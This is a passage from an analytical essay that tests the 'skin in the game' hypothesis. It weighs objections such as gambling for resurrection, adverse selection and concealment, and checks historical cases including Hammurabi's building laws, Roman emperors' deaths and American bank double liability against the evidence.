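Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that this can happen even when the leader has no secret knowledge. They score the outcome of a war from 0 (total defeat) to 1, and a leader stays in power if more than half of the people whose support she needs still back her. Suppose there are 200 of them, and each backs her with a probability equal to the score. By their formula, a settlement at 0.3 gives her a 0.2% chance of staying. A gamble with even odds of 0.6 or 0 has the same average outcome for the country, but it gives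 her a 46% chance. She would even prefer a gamble with a one-in-three chance of 0.6 and otherwise total defeat to the settlement, because it gives her a 31% chance, although it is worse for the country on average. If the war stood at 0.7, her position would be almost safe and she would avoid gambles.

Goemans and Fey explain Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare this way. They argue that by the end of 1916 German leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they launched the campaign knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The case fits the model, but leaders who merely expected too much of their submarines could have made the same choice.

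The best reply is that people usually become more careful as ruin approaches, provided they can still avoid it. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) models an investor who must stop at a costly threshold, such as forced liquidation. Near the threshold she takes less risk than would maximise the growth of her wealth, because crossing it would cost her future profits. The strength of this effect depends on how severe the liquidation is. So a leader who can keep her job by making a modest peace has a reason to make it, and leaders start gambling for resurrection when caution can no longer save them.

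A principal can therefore reduce the gambling by offering the leader an honourable exit. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when losing office is less punishing. But milder punishment also weakens the threat that kept the adventurous leader from starting the war. Citizens might avoid this trade-off by punishing a leader more for each month spent prolonging a lost war than for losing it. They would then need to know when the war was lost, and in Downs and Rocke's model they don't.

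### Dangers people cannot see or control

Exposure deters people only from dangers they recognize. A manager who can pay 20% of every loss rejects B if she knows that losses come in 5% of periods, but chooses it if she thinks the figure is 3.7%. She would need hundreds of periods of data to tell those two figures apart, so even a sensible manager could make this mistake. A larger penalty would make up for a small error, but not for the unquestioning confidence of some chief executives who put their savings into their own companies.

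Exposure might lead people to discover dangers they would otherwise have missed. A builder who will live in a house has a better reason to pay for a soil survey than one who will sell it. But she has to suspect that something could be wrong with the soil, and someone has to be able to detect the problem.

People may understand a danger they are exposed to and still be unable to control it. Airline passengers have as much to lose as the pilot, but their exposure doesn't make the flight safer because they can't land the plane. Control can also be partial. Suppose one legislator's vote decides the outcome of one in every hundred votes on war. A personal penalty that she would pay $1 million to avoid then counts for only about $10,000 when she decides how to vote. This weakens Nader's proposal to draft legislators who vote for war, at least in a large legislature where most votes are not close.

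The obvious answer is to expose the people who do have control. Shavell similarly argues that holding employers liable for their employees, or parent companies for their subsidiaries, reduces risk to the extent that the employer or parent has assets at stake and can control the other party's actions.

### Who takes the job, and what they hide

A penalty also affects who takes the job. Suppose a fund requires its managers to follow strategy B and bear 20% of the loss. An applicant who correctly puts the chance of a loss at 5% expects to lose 1.2 and turns the job down. One who puts it at 2% expects to earn 4.8 and accepts, so the fund hires a manager who underestimates the danger. People who enjoy danger might also accept, with much the same result for the investors.

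Shavell notes that, in his model, banning liability insurance could drive people out of a risky activity only if they dislike risk. He adds that their leaving could be good or bad for society, depending on whether they should have been doing the activity at all.

Selection can also favor better decision-makers. In Leland and Pyle's model, entrepreneurs keep a large stake when they know their project is good. Similarly, an incompetent surgeon who knows her own record may avoid a hospital that penalizes surgeons for their mistakes. Exposure should attract better people where applicants differ mainly in skill and know how skilled they are, but worse people where they differ mainly in how much they fear danger or how badly they misjudge it.

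People who stay in an exposed job may become too careful. A fire chief who would lose her pension if any of her crew died might keep the crew outside a burning house with people still in it. Shavell expects that someone who dislikes risk and can pay for any harm she causes would take more care than the harm justifies if she were liable for every accident. He also suggests that too few teenagers might drive if nobody could insure them. In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens have to worry about leaders who are too passive as well as leaders who are too aggressive.

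Personal exposure may also lead a decision-maker to hide her mistakes. Suppose a mistake will cost her $100,000 if it is discovered, and hiding it cuts the chance of discovery from 100% to 10%. Hiding it is then worth $90,000 to her. If the penalty is ten times as large and she can pay it, hiding the mistake is worth $900,000. If she hides it, her colleagues cannot learn from it, and a patient or customer who could have been warned stays in danger.

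Escaping detection and being unable to pay are different problems, although *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that earlier writers used the same terms for both. If the authorities catch one offender in two, they can restore the incentive by doubling the penalty, but only if offenders can pay the larger amount. Where offenders can influence their chances of being caught, the larger penalty also gives them more reason to hide what they did.

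Employers can discourage concealment by punishing it heavily and treating honestly reported mistakes leniently. A negligence rule, which holds people liable only for carelessness, also helps because careful people have no reason to hide a bad result. Both approaches reduce decision-makers' exposure to the harm itself. A doctor who fears a lawsuit for every bad result may order needless tests or say nothing about an error, and a promise of leniency addresses both problems by reducing what she stands to lose.

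### Failures that come too late

Cobb retells a thought experiment of Taleb's that also shows the limits of the filter. A hundred people go to a casino, each with their own money, and gambler number 28 goes bust. Gambler number 29 can carry on, and might learn something. If one person instead goes to the casino a hundred days in a row and goes bust on day 28, they can't play on any of the remaining days.

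The filter can work only when others survive a failure. In Econlib's review of *Skin in the Game*, Kling quotes Taleb's prediction that a system without skin in the game will eventually blow up and, "if it survives," repair itself that way.

People often prepare for a disaster only after they have experienced one like it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that learning this way guarantees extinction when the disaster is total and irreversible, because the evidence arrives too late to use. For the same reason, removing bad decision-makers after they cause such a disaster would come too late.

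### How far the replies go

Taleb and Sandis's main defence is that they called exposure necessary, not sufficient. This is a fair answer to objections based on limited means, the one-life limit, private gains, ignorance or lack of control, because in each case exposure merely does too little. They can consistently ask for insurance, inspection or better information as well.

The defence that exposure may still be necessary for safety is much less helpful where exposure does harm, as when a threat of punishment prolongs a war, fills a job with gamblers or leads people to hide their errors. Someone deciding whether to increase a penalty has to compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. Taleb and Sandis's demand for some exposure "regardless of context" rules out that comparison, unless even the smallest amount will satisfy it.

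Their filter argument is a good response to the problems of ignorance and overconfidence, because a person who cannot be deterred can still go bankrupt. It also partly addresses the worry about selection, since a dangerous job that attracts gamblers should also lose them faster. But the failures that remove them also harm other people. The argument does not address gambling for resurrection at all, because in that case the prospect of removal makes the agent gamble.

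For systemic risks, Taleb and Sandis argue instead that "some decisions should never be taken by a certain class of people". Taleb and colleagues develop a rule of this kind in their paper on the precautionary principle. Under the rule, nobody should take an action that might cause irreversible harm to everyone unless those who propose it show with near-certainty that it is safe. They reason that the harm of total ruin is effectively infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They would apply the rule to genetically modified crops but not in general to nuclear energy, whose possible harm they consider more limited and better understood.

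A ban solves the problems of the one-life limit and the late filter. It also solves the problem of limited means, because if nobody may take the risk, there is no disaster to pay for. But it works by taking the decision away, so it would work equally well on people with nothing at stake. Somebody must also decide which dangers are systemic, and that person may be wrong about crops or reactors and may suffer little from the mistake. Treating ruin as infinitely bad does not help when both options carry some risk of it, for instance if refusing a new crop could itself lead to a global famine. The decision-maker then still has to compare the probabilities.

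Gambling for resurrection, concealment and excessive caution survive all of these replies. So does bad selection wherever the first failure is very costly.

### What each objection predicts

Each objection implies something that a researcher could look for.

| Where exposure should fail | What a researcher should observe |
|---|---|
| Limited means | People take more care as they have more to lose, but penalties beyond what they own change nothing. |
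| One life | People who share a danger take similar care whether they put ten others at risk or ten thousand. |
| Private gain | Among people with equal exposure, those with more to gain take more risk. |
| Gambling for resurrection | Risk-taking jumps when failure looks certain, and falls when the person has an acceptable way out. |
| Ignorance and overconfidence | People lose their own fortunes or lives in the same disasters as their clients. Exposure prevents familiar accidents better than unfamiliar ones. |
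| Selection | A new penalty changes who applies, and the recruits take more risk than the people who left. |
| Lack of control | The same penalty improves results where the person can influence them and has no effect elsewhere. |
| Excessive caution and concealment | People refuse more difficult cases, or report fewer errors while the harm to others stays the same. |
| Late filter | Removing people who fail improves safety where failures are small and frequent, but not where they are rare and enormous. |

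Prorok (2013) applies the prediction about gambling to civil wars. Leaders whom supporters and opponents hold responsible for a war are more likely to face punishment if it goes badly, so they should prolong losing wars more than leaders who can avoid blame.

If a penalty makes solvent banks more careful and nearly bankrupt ones more reckless, the two effects could cancel out, and a study of all banks together might find no effect. Researchers would have to group the banks by how sound their finances were before the penalty was introduced, because a bank's finances afterwards depend partly on the risks it took in response.

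## Do the historical cases show what they are said to show?

Taleb and Sandis write that the ancients knew people hide tail risks and had simple rules to stop them. If so, the hypothesis has thousands of years of experience behind it. But a historical case is good evidence only if the event happened, somebody enforced the rule, and we know how people fared without it. At least one of the famous cases has no ancient source, others involve a different kind of danger, and nobody seems to have compared outcomes with and without the rule for any of them.

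### Hammurabi's builder

Hammurabi ruled Babylon from 1792 to 1750 BC. Taleb and Sandis call one of his laws "the best risk-management rule ever": if a house collapses and kills its owner, the builder must die. It is the first of five laws on bad building, which modern editors number 229 to 233. *Exercise Codex Hammurabi*, a teaching text that apparently uses the Assyriologist Martha Roth's translation, gives all five:

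| Law | What happens | What the builder owes |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | The house collapses and kills the householder | His life |
| 230 | It kills the householder's son | The life of one of his own sons |
| 231 | It kills a slave | A slave of comparable value |
| 232 | It destroys property | Replacement of the property, and a new house at his own expense |
| 233 | A wall buckles | Repairs, paid for with his own silver |

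The death penalty applies to a builder who "does not make his work sound", so the law seems to require bad work as well as a collapse. It is unclear how a court would have decided whether a collapse was due to bad work or bad luck.

Law 230 fits the hypothesis badly because the son who is put to death made none of the decisions. The threat might still make his father build carefully, as Nader's proposal to draft legislators' relatives might make legislators careful. But the law doesn't filter out bad builders, because it leaves them alive and free to build again.

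It is doubtful whether judges applied these laws. Many court records survive from Hammurabi's reign and the years after it, but no decision in them refers to a collection of laws, according to the historian Marc Van De Mieroop, quoted in Live Science's *Code of Hammurabi*. The historian Amanda Podany makes the same point in an interview for Kiger's *How the Code of Hammurabi Influenced Modern Legal Systems* (2022). She adds that most punishments at the time were fines, "no matter what the laws said".

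The collection would also have made a poor handbook for judges. Under one law, a man who accepts goods for safekeeping without a proper document is a thief and must die, but under another, Van De Mieroop points out, the owner of such goods has no claim if the keeper denies having them. Dominique Charpin, a historian of Mesopotamian law, notes that even a literate person would have struggled to look up a law on the stone monument, which is more than two metres tall. Van De Mieroop thinks Hammurabi put it up mainly to show how just he was. In the epilogue, the king invites any wronged man to have the stone read aloud to him and calm his troubled heart.

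Other scholars think the collection reflects actual practice more closely. Kiger reports the view that it grew out of existing laws and earlier court cases, and the historian Dawn McCormack told him that it gives insight into how laws applied to different groups of people. The lack of citations in court records does not refute this, since a judge can follow a custom without citing the monument that records it. Babylonian builders may well have paid compensation when houses they built collapsed. But the part of the story people repeat is that builders were executed, and there is no known record of a court executing one.

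Taleb and Sandis could accept fines, because they allow people to pay money instead of suffering the same kind of harm they caused. The case would then support ordinary liability like that in laws 231 to 233, but would not be evidence for or against the death penalty.

According to Podany, a collection of laws from about 300 years before Hammurabi, under King Ur-Namma, had proportionally more fines and fewer physical punishments. Comparing the two periods is a weak test of whether harsher punishments made houses safer, because Podany thinks the courts probably worked in much the same way throughout, and nobody knows how many houses fell down in either period.

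### The Roman engineer under his arch

In another popular story, a Roman engineer had to stand under each new arch as workers hoisted the capstone into place. People usually quote the story in the words of Michael Armstrong, who was born in the twentieth century, and no ancient source for the custom is known.

The details are odd too. Builders put up a stone arch on a wooden frame, which still carries the weight when the last stone goes in, so the danger comes when they take the frame away. An engineer who stood underneath then would have a good reason to get the shape of the arch right, but much less reason to worry about a foundation that might sink over the next thirty years.

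The Roman architect Vitruvius describes a Greek law that put architects' property at risk, not their lives. In the preface to the tenth book of his treatise on building, he says that an architect at Ephesus had to pledge his property when he gave an estimate for a public building. If the cost ran more than a quarter over, the city took the excess from him. Vitruvius wished that the Romans had such a law, which suggests that Roman architects were not already staking their lives on their work.

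In AD 27, a wooden amphitheatre collapsed at Fidenae, just north of Rome. Dyrud (2013), in *Ancient Structural Failures and Modern Incarnations*, puts the dead at about 20,000, while the historian Tacitus reported 50,000 people crushed or maimed. Tacitus blamed the builder, a former slave called Atilius, who was after "sordid profits" and had neither laid the foundations on solid ground nor fastened the timbers properly. Taleb and Sandis describe almost exactly this kind of builder, one who hides the risk in the foundation.

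According to Tacitus, the Senate banished Atilius, barred anyone worth less than 400,000 sesterces from putting on gladiatorial shows, and banned amphitheatres on ground that had not been tested. The wealth requirement resembles the minimum asset rules that Shavell analysed, while the ground-testing requirement is a safety regulation that would apply whatever the builder had to lose. So the Senate of AD 27 does not seem to have thought that exposure was enough. In AD 140 the wooden upper seating of the Circus Maximus in Rome collapsed and killed 1,112 people, but one later disaster is weak evidence about whether the measures worked unless we know how many other stands stayed up.

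### How Roman emperors died

In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb argues that risk-takers ran most past societies. As evidence, he says that "less than a third of Roman emperors died in their beds", a claim that can be checked, unlike the arch story.

In *Causes of death among the Caesars* (2005), Retief and Cilliers counted 77 emperors who ruled from Rome between 27 BC and AD 476, leaving out usurpers Rome never recognised. In *Cherry-picking meets ignorance of human nature meets naive interpretation of history* (2018), a reader's hostile review of Taleb's book, Alex Lynch made his own count from a longer list.

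| Cause of death | Retief and Cilliers | Lynch |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 25 (32%) | 26 (31%) |
| Murder or execution | 39 (51%) | 34 (40%) |
| Suicide | 6 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Battle | 5 (6%) | 14 (17%) |
| Other or unknown | 2 (3%) | 3 (4%) |
| Total | 77 | 84 |

Taleb's figure is narrowly right on both counts. One more natural death in Retief and Cilliers's list would bring the share above a third, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count Carus's death as natural because lightning supposedly killed him.

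A shorter list gives a different result. The aerospace engineer Joseph Saleh studied the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius (died AD 395). *Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019), a press summary of his work, reports that 43 of them (62%) died by assassination, by suicide or in combat. Saleh warns that ancient sources often disagree about how an emperor died.

In *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Saleh's list and estimated that about 25% of emperors would never have died violently, however long they had reigned. People often misquote this figure as the share who died naturally. It is lower than 38% because some emperors died of illness before a rival could kill them. This gives some support to Taleb's further claim that many who died in bed would have fallen to a coup or in battle if they had lived longer. But the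 estimate depends on the shape of a curve at very long reigns, which were few, and it was 22% in the first version of the model. When Ramos and colleagues extended the list to all 175 emperors down to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, about 57% had escaped a violent death.

The bigger problem is that most of the others did not die in battle. Taleb gives his figure straight after a passage about emperors who fought in the front line, and Lynch complains that readers will imagine most of them died there. By Lynch's count, only one in six did, including those who died in captivity after a battle. Rivals, guards and mutinous soldiers killed far more.

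Being murdered by a rival is different from sharing a danger one has imposed on others, as an emperor does when he fights beside his soldiers. The rival may simply want something the emperor has. A review at Fourmilab treats the violent deaths as a consequence of the emperors' errors, and sometimes that must be true, since an emperor who lost wars or failed to pay his troops was easier to overthrow. But emperors could also be killed for good decisions. The Praetorian Guard killed Pertinax in AD 193, after less than three months, when he tried to restore discipline among them, and then auctioned off the throne.

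The timing of the deaths does not fit well with punishment for errors either. Saleh found that the risk was highest in the first year, before most decisions could have turned out badly, and then fell until about the eighth. (His university, Georgia Tech (2020), reported that two-thirds of all emperors died violently in their first year, which cannot be right if only 62% died violently at all.) The risk rose again after twelve years. In an article from Agência FAPESP, Francisco Rodrigues, who worked on the reanalysis, suggests that by then rivals may have given up waiting for the throne. Ramos and colleagues also found that emperors who had inherited power tended to last longer than those who had got it in other ways, and none of these patterns depends on how well an emperor governed.

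The early deaths could be a sign that the filter removed weak emperors quickly and left stronger ones. The press summary of Saleh's study compares these deaths to the early failure of machine parts that never worked properly. But this filter selected for the ability to keep the throne, which a ruler can do by bribing the army or killing his relatives.

The more dangerous periods of the Roman Empire seem to have been worse governed, though one might expect the opposite if danger had made emperors more careful. Of the 18 emperors in Retief and Cilliers's list before AD 193, ten died naturally, and the average reign was 12.7 years. Of the 59 after that, only 15 died naturally, and the average reign was six years. But the later period included the civil wars and invasions of the third century, and this disorder was probably more a cause of the murders than a result of them, so the figures do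 not show that exposure made things worse. To test whether it did, historians would have to compare emperors of the same period who faced different degrees of danger, and measure the harm each did to his subjects.

The danger did not deter people from seeking the throne. The publisher's description of *Emperors Don't Die in Bed*, a history of the emperors' deaths, mentions eager candidates constantly coming forward to seize it. This may be another example of the selection problem.

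Battle deaths are better evidence of real exposure, but some of them fit Taleb's argument poorly. Julian shared his soldiers' danger, yet he still led them deep into Persia in AD 363 on a disastrous campaign. He died there of a wound, and his successor had to give up territory to get the army home. Lynch adds that good commanders are rare and that an army which puts them in the front line will lose some of them. He cites Stonewall Jackson, the Confederate general whom his own side shot by accident in the American Civil War.

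### Sea law, a Catalan banker and parachute packers

Taleb and Sandis trace the "unconditional sharing of losses" at sea to the *Lex Rhodia*, the sea law of the Greek island of Rhodes, which they date to 800 BC. That date is traditional, and the law survives only in a discussion by Roman lawyers in the *Digest*, a legal compilation from the sixth century AD. Merchants and courts certainly used the rule, and it is still part of maritime law as general average.

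The loss is shared only when a captain sacrifices some property to save the rest, for instance by throwing cargo overboard in a storm. Suppose he owns a ship worth 500 and carries goods worth 300 for one merchant and 200 for another. If he throws out 100 worth of the first merchant's goods, without the rule that merchant would lose 100 and the captain would lose nothing. Under the rule, everyone pays a tenth of what they had at stake, so the captain pays 50, the first merchant 30 and the second 20.

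The Rhodian law gives the captain a reason not to throw out more cargo than he needs to, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also insures the first merchant, cutting his loss from 100 to 30, so he is less exposed to a bad decision about where to stow his goods. The law is therefore a good example of sharing losses, but only partly an example of putting the decision-maker at risk.

Under fourteenth-century Catalan law, bankers who could not repay their depositors could face the death penalty. In 1360, according to the usual account, the authorities beheaded Francesc Castelló in front of his own bank in Barcelona. If so, this rule was enforced at least once, and we cannot say the same of Hammurabi's. But Castelló's bank failed even though he had faced this penalty all along. His execution may have made other bankers more careful, or it may have led the careful ones to leave banking, and a single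 case cannot show which. A historian would need to compare bank failures in Barcelona with those in cities that let failed bankers live, much as economists have done for American banks whose owners faced extra liability.

Parachute packers are a more promising case. In the usual version of the story, too many parachutes were failing in the Second World War until an officer made the packers jump with parachutes they had packed themselves, and the failures stopped. Versions differ on the details and rarely include the unit's name or a source for the failure rate. Whether or not the story is true, the US Army does train its parachute riggers to jump and expects them to be willing to use any parachute they have packed.

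Requiring parachute packers to jump with parachutes they packed might reduce failures because the packer controls the danger, she repeats the task many times, and a failure is obvious at once. But armies also train packers thoroughly and inspect their work. Without failure rates from before and after the requirement, or from packers who never jump, nobody can say how much jumping adds to safety.

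### Looking only at what survived

Some Roman bridges and aqueducts have stood for two thousand years, but their survival doesn't show that the rules their builders lived under led to better construction. Most badly built Roman structures, such as Atilius's amphitheatre, are gone, so the surviving ones are not a representative sample.

Suppose that engineers who had to stand under their bridges built 500, and engineers who didn't built another 500. If 25 bridges from each group remain, standing under them made no difference; if 45 remain from the first group and five from the second, it made a large one. A tourist sees fifty bridges either way. To tell whether the custom worked, she would have to know which group built each bridge and how many have fallen. Taleb makes the same complaint about financial data that omits failed firms.

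Successes are also more likely to be retold. A commander who made his parachute packers jump and saw no improvement would have little to tell, so we would expect to find a collection of anecdotes in which exposure worked even if it usually did nothing.

The Economist's *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018) praises Taleb's illustrations of the idea but objects that his criticism of Western politicians for intervening in Libya in 2011 leaves out the alternative. It argues that the people with most at stake were the citizens of Benghazi, who might have been massacred if NATO had stayed away, and that staying out of Rwanda also had consequences. The intervention may still have been unwise, but one cannot judge a decision made by people without skin in the game by its bad results alone.

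Lynch's own historical counterexample is weaker. He says that Southern planters, who had a great deal at stake in slavery, defended it, while Northern abolitionists with no stake in cotton ended it. But the planters' stake was in the profits, and the harm fell on the people they enslaved, so in Taleb's sense the planters lacked skin in the game. The example does show that a large financial interest in an activity can make people worse judges of it.

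### Are old rules evidence in themselves?

Taleb's best reply is that a rule that has lasted for centuries has already passed a test. Under what he calls the Lindy effect, the longer something like a book or a custom has survived, the longer we should expect it to last. On this view it doesn't matter much that nobody in Babylon kept statistics, because people would have dropped a rule that did more harm than good.

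Lynch answers that useless things survive too. He describes a healer in South Asia whose family has treated cancer with tree bark for generations and who still draws enormous queues, although cancer patients ought to be able to notice when a cure fails. He argues that sayings may last because they sound good. That seems to fit the story of the engineer under the arch, although the story may not be old.

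The reply is much stronger for some rules than for others. Merchants who disliked sharing losses at sea could see what the rule cost them and had good reason to press for a different one, but it has lasted. Its survival is decent evidence that it was useful to merchants, though not necessarily that it made captains more careful.

According to Live Science, scribes were still copying Hammurabi's laws in the fifth century BC, more than a thousand years after his death, because they had become a classic. A text can last that long without anyone enforcing it. In modern law, the death penalty for bad builders has largely disappeared, but the duty to pay for repairs is common. French law, for example, makes builders liable for serious structural defects for ten years. If survival counts as evidence, it favours laws 232 and 233, which require builders to make repairs at their own expense, over the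 death penalty that Taleb and Sandis admire.

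## Did bankers who stood to lose more of their own money take fewer risks?

From the Civil War to the Great Depression, most American bank shareholders faced double liability. If their bank failed, they lost their investment and could have to pay up to the same amount again, so a $100 share could cost its owner $200. Some states instead gave shareholders of state-regulated banks limited liability, known as single liability, under which they could lose only their investment. Economists can therefore compare similar banks whose owners had more or less to lose.

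### How the extra liability worked

About half of the American states had imposed double liability by the early 1850s, according to Bodenhorn's *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (2015). In the 1860s Congress applied it to every national (federally chartered) bank. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) quotes Senator John Sherman, an architect of the national banking system, as saying the aim was to keep a bank's shareholders and directors out of "hazardous operations".

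When a national bank failed, a federal official called the Comptroller of the Currency took it over and sold its assets to repay depositors. If that did not raise enough, he billed the shareholders in proportion to their shares. Suppose a bank's shareholders had originally paid in $100,000. If the bank still owed its depositors $60,000, the owner of a $100 share had to pay $60. If it owed them $150,000, he had to pay the full $100, and the depositors lost the other $50,000.

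Shareholders could not easily avoid liability by selling their shares. If an owner knew that the bank was insolvent when he transferred his shares, the transfer was void. Bank examiners also noted whether owners were rich enough to pay. Even so, *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) reports that the Comptroller collected only 41% of the $6.8 million he demanded between 1870 and 1879. Some shareholders were insolvent themselves, and others could not be found. This judgment-proof problem was probably worst in a depression, when a shareholder's bank and his other investments failed together.

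Martin Van Buren, a governor of New York who later became president, warned that double liability would attract shareholders of "low character", presumably because people with money to lose would stay away. Aldunate and colleagues say the evidence does not support his warning.

Double liability largely disappeared after 1933. Many shareholders, including many who had played no part in running the banks, resented being billed during the Depression, when they were already in financial trouble. The new federal deposit insurance also seemed to make their payments unnecessary. Politicians abandoned the rule for these reasons, rather than because of evidence that it failed to make bankers careful. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller later argued that the country "took a wrong turn".

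### New England's bank presidents and their wives

Koudijs and colleagues compared presidents of New England national banks between 1867 and 1880, who worked under the same rule but had different amounts to lose. These men usually ran their banks and owned a large part of them. An examiner wrote of the president of the Biddeford National Bank that "his word is law". Among about a hundred presidents whose shareholdings are on record, the average stake was 20% of the bank and the median 12%. They drew a flat salary and no bonus.

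Under the common law, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property when they married. His creditors could seize it, along with the income from her land. Between 1844 and 1862, each New England state passed a married women's property act that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The acts covered only marriages that took place after they passed, because the US Constitution forbids states to impair existing contracts. They also excluded anything a husband gave his wife, so he could not protect his own money by giving it to her. Massachusetts passed its act in May 1855, so two presidents of neighbouring banks there could have different amounts at risk in 1873 because one had married in 1854 and the other in 1856.

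In a VoxEU article, the same economists give the example of a banker with $100 who marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails, he loses the $75 and may owe $75 more. If the couple married before the act, they would have to pay this out of their remaining $125, so they could lose up to $150 in total. If they married after it, the regulator could take only the husband's remaining $25, so they could lose at most $100.

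The wife's property gives the banker a fallback, and Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer proved that fallbacks of this kind make people less averse to risk. The fallback matters most for a banker who has put nearly all his own money into the bank. If the bank fails, he loses everything he owns, whether depositors get back half their money or nine-tenths. He therefore has little reason to prefer a loan with a small possible loss to one with a large possible loss.

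One example is the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston, which Elijah Drew founded in 1872. He owned about 15% of it. He had married his second wife in 1855, after the Massachusetts act, and she inherited $250,000 in 1873. His own main asset was a heavily mortgaged apartment building. Drew kept little cash in the bank, rolled over bad loans and paid dividends against the examiner's advice. One large loan turned out to depend on land speculation in Houston. When the borrower defaulted in January 1877, depositors ran on the bank and it went into liquidation. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and collected nothing. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank, but she changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost.

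Edwin McNeil of Litchfield, Connecticut, had also married after his state's act. He broke the rules by lending mostly to one local railroad, but the railroad did well, and he collected good dividends on his shares. Anyone could pick either story as an example, so the comparison has to include all the banks.

Koudijs and colleagues had full information on the presidents of 413 of the 494 national banks open in New England in 1873. They called a president protected if he had married after an act. Protected presidents were about ten years younger than the rest (51 against 61 in 1870), and younger men might take more risks anyway, so the researchers compared presidents of similar age, in the same county and year, who had first married at similar ages. They also controlled for town size, which determined a bank's required capital. They could control for all of this at once because the states acted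 at different times and some widowers remarried after an act. The table shows their estimates with and without the fuller set of controls.

| Measure | Average bank | Difference under a protected president, same state | Difference, same county, similar age and age at first marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities as a share of capital, before the 1873 panic | 134% | +9.6 points | +7.8 points |
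| Bad loans written down, as a share of all loans, 1870–73 | under 0.5% | −0.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | +4.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Mortgages, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | +3.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Total earnings 1873–78, as a share of 1873 capital | 26% | −3.2 points | −4.9 points |
| Change in deposits, 1873–78 | +1% | 11% lower | 13% lower |
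| Change in loans, 1873–78 | −10% | 7% lower | 11% lower |

The ratio of loans and securities to capital measures leverage, the extent to which a bank lends and invests other people's money on top of its owners'. A rise of 9.6 points would move a typical bank from the middle of the range to about a third of the way down from the top. Leverage at either level would be low by modern standards.

Banks run by protected presidents had about as many overdue loans as other banks but wrote down fewer of them, though the figures for both are small. Writing down a loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, so a president who delayed it could keep drawing money from a weakening bank.

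National banks could not lend more than 10% of their paid-in capital to one person on his personal credit, and could not make new loans against land. After the panic of 1873, examiners found more oversized loans and more mortgages at banks with protected presidents. Some of the mortgages were legal, since a bank could take land as extra security once a loan had gone bad, but they were still a sign of bad lending. Three banks in Providence, Rhode Island, all with protected presidents, had lent huge sums to the textile firm A. & W. Sprague and recorded the loans as safe commercial paper. When Sprague went bankrupt, the three banks had to write off around 80% of their loans. The study included only 121 protected presidents, so these three disasters could account for a noticeable part of the difference in average earnings, but they cannot explain why protected presidents wrote down fewer bad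 loans before the panic.

Leverage explained little of the damage. When Koudijs and colleagues also controlled for each bank's leverage in 1873, the later differences in earnings, deposits and loans shrank by 6% to 13%. The rest presumably came from which loans the presidents made and how they reacted to the panic. A depositor could not easily have seen either in a balance sheet.

### Was it the liability or the men?

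The differences in leverage and later losses were largest where the wife's family was rich compared with the husband's. This is the best evidence against the possibility that bold men ended up both protected and in charge of risky banks. The act could shield a man only to the extent that his wife had property, but his boldness would affect his lending whatever she owned. Controlling for the wealth of the household and of both families did not change the estimate for leverage.

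The researchers also looked for signs that men had delayed their weddings until an act passed, and found none. Few of the men can have been thinking in the 1840s about how they would run a bank in the 1870s. Remarriage is harder to rule out as a source of bias, because about 45% of the protected presidents had married more than once, compared with 11% of the others. Koudijs and colleagues treat the death of a first wife as chance, which seems right, but widowers choose whether to remarry, and those who do may differ from other widowers.

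Riskier banks might also have chosen protected presidents. To deal with this, the researchers looked at what happened within the same bank when its president changed, which removes any lasting difference between banks. Across 142 such changes, leverage was 4.5 points higher under a protected president, less than half the main estimate of 9.6, and the margin of error runs from about zero to nine points. This is weaker evidence than the main estimate, although a new president may need several years to change a bank's lending. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size seems uncertain. The version in the *Journal of Finance* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) reports the same pattern of higher leverage, slower recognition of losses and more risky or fraudulent loans.

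The study mostly measures how much risk the bank took and how much it lost, and it measures harm to other people only indirectly. Deposits fell because depositors withdrew money, so the fall doesn't show how much they lost. The extra fall in lending affected outsiders, because local businesses depended on these banks for credit.

Presidents with everything at stake might have been too careful, refusing loans worth making. Koudijs and colleagues examined which of 912 manufacturing firms had installed steam engines in 1870, an expensive new technology that usually required credit. Firms used steam more often in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference how much of that capital was controlled by protected presidents. There is therefore no sign that liability held back investment, but the test is rough. It uses county totals and a single technology, and could easily miss a modest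 loss of good loans.

### State banks in the Great Depression

Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks between 1929 and February 1933. Six states in their sample had single liability: Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia. The researchers matched them with neighbouring double-liability states, such as Georgia for Alabama and Massachusetts for Connecticut. They kept each of the eight pairs within one Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the crisis in very different ways. They also compared only banks of similar size, since small banks failed far more often.

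A bank counted as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, sold itself to another bank or had to raise new capital to replace losses. Just under 29% of double-liability banks were distressed, compared with about 37% of single-liability banks. Distress was therefore 8.4 percentage points, or 29%, more common under single liability. If liability made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

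Sales to other banks account for much of the gap. Single-liability banks were 69% more likely to be sold and 20% more likely to close permanently. Most buyers in this period were rescuing a damaged bank, and the combined banks wrote down capital in 84% of the deals with adequate records. Owners who faced a second payment also had more reason to find a buyer before their bank failed, so double liability by itself should have led to more sales, not fewer.

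This comparison can isolate changes in behavior better than most studies of bank capital. If a regulator makes shareholders put in more money at the start, the bank can survive larger losses even if nobody behaves differently. Money from double liability arrived only after a bank had failed, so it could not keep the bank open. If double liability made failure rarer, it must have done so by changing what somebody did beforehand.

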